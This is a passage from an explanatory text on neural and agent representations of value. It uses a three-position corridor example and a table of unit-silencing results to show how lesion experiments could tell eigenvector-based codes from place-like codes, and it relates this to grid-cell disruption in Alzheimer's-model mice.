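Disrupting units could distinguish an agent that stores eigenvectors from one that stores places. Take the three-position corridor again, with a reward of 1 at the right-hand end and γ = 0.9. One agent has a unit for each wave and adds them up to get the values of the three positions. Another has a place-like unit for each position. Both start with the same values, but silencing a unit affects them differently:

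| Silenced unit | Value of left | Value of middle | Value of right | Choice from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.54 | 3.10 | 4.36 | Right |
| Slow wave (1, 0, −1) | 3.45 | 3.10 | 3.45 | No preference |
| Fast wave (1, −2, 1) | 2.42 | 3.33 | 4.24 | Right |
| Place-like unit for the right-hand end | 2.54 | 3.10 | 0 | Left |

If the first agent loses its slow wave, it can no longer tell the two ends apart, but losing the fast wave doesn't change its choice. If one of the second agent's units is silent, the agent misjudges only the place that unit represents.

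This works only if the researcher silences individual units. Subtracting the slow wave from the combined activity of all the units would also make the two ends indistinguishable to an agent with place-like units, because that wave describes the difference between the ends. The result would show that the agent uses information about position, but not which code it uses.

Experiments on animals can't yet be this precise. Dorrell and Whittington point to mice with genetic changes that mimic Alzheimer's disease. These mice have disrupted grid cells and path-integrate poorly, which supports a link between the two but can't show whether the lost patterns were eigenvectors.
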